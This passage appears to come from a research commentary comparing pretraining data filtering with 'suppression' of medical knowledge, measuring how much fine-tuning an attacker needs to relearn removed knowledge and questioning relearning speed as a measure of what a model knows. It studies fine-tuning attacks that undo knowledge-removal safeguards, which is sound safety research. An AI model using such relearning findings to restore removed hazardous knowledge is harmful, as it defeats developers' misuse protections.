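In the largest model, suppression multiplied the required fine-tuning by about 20 while barely changing the loss on general text. But the 2.09 million tokens required are only 0.01% of the number used in pretraining, so an attacker could easily supply them. On medical questions, suppression's advantage over token filtering disappeared by the end of a longer attack. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once and did not test hazardous subjects.

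These figures make filtering look far weaker than it did in *Deep Ignorance*, but Glarou and Jaggi measured average loss on medical papers, which can fall quickly as a model learns their vocabulary and format. *Deep Ignorance* used WMDP, which tests knowledge of particular facts. Glarou and Jaggi's filter also left some medical text in the data, and their models were much smaller.

Their result makes relearning speed harder to use as a measure of what a model knows. Suppression may have removed medical knowledge that got past the filter, or it may have made the weights harder to change through fine-tuning. Glarou and Jaggi do not determine which. Either effect would help a developer prevent misuse, but only removing the leftover knowledge would bring the model closer to one that had never seen the data.
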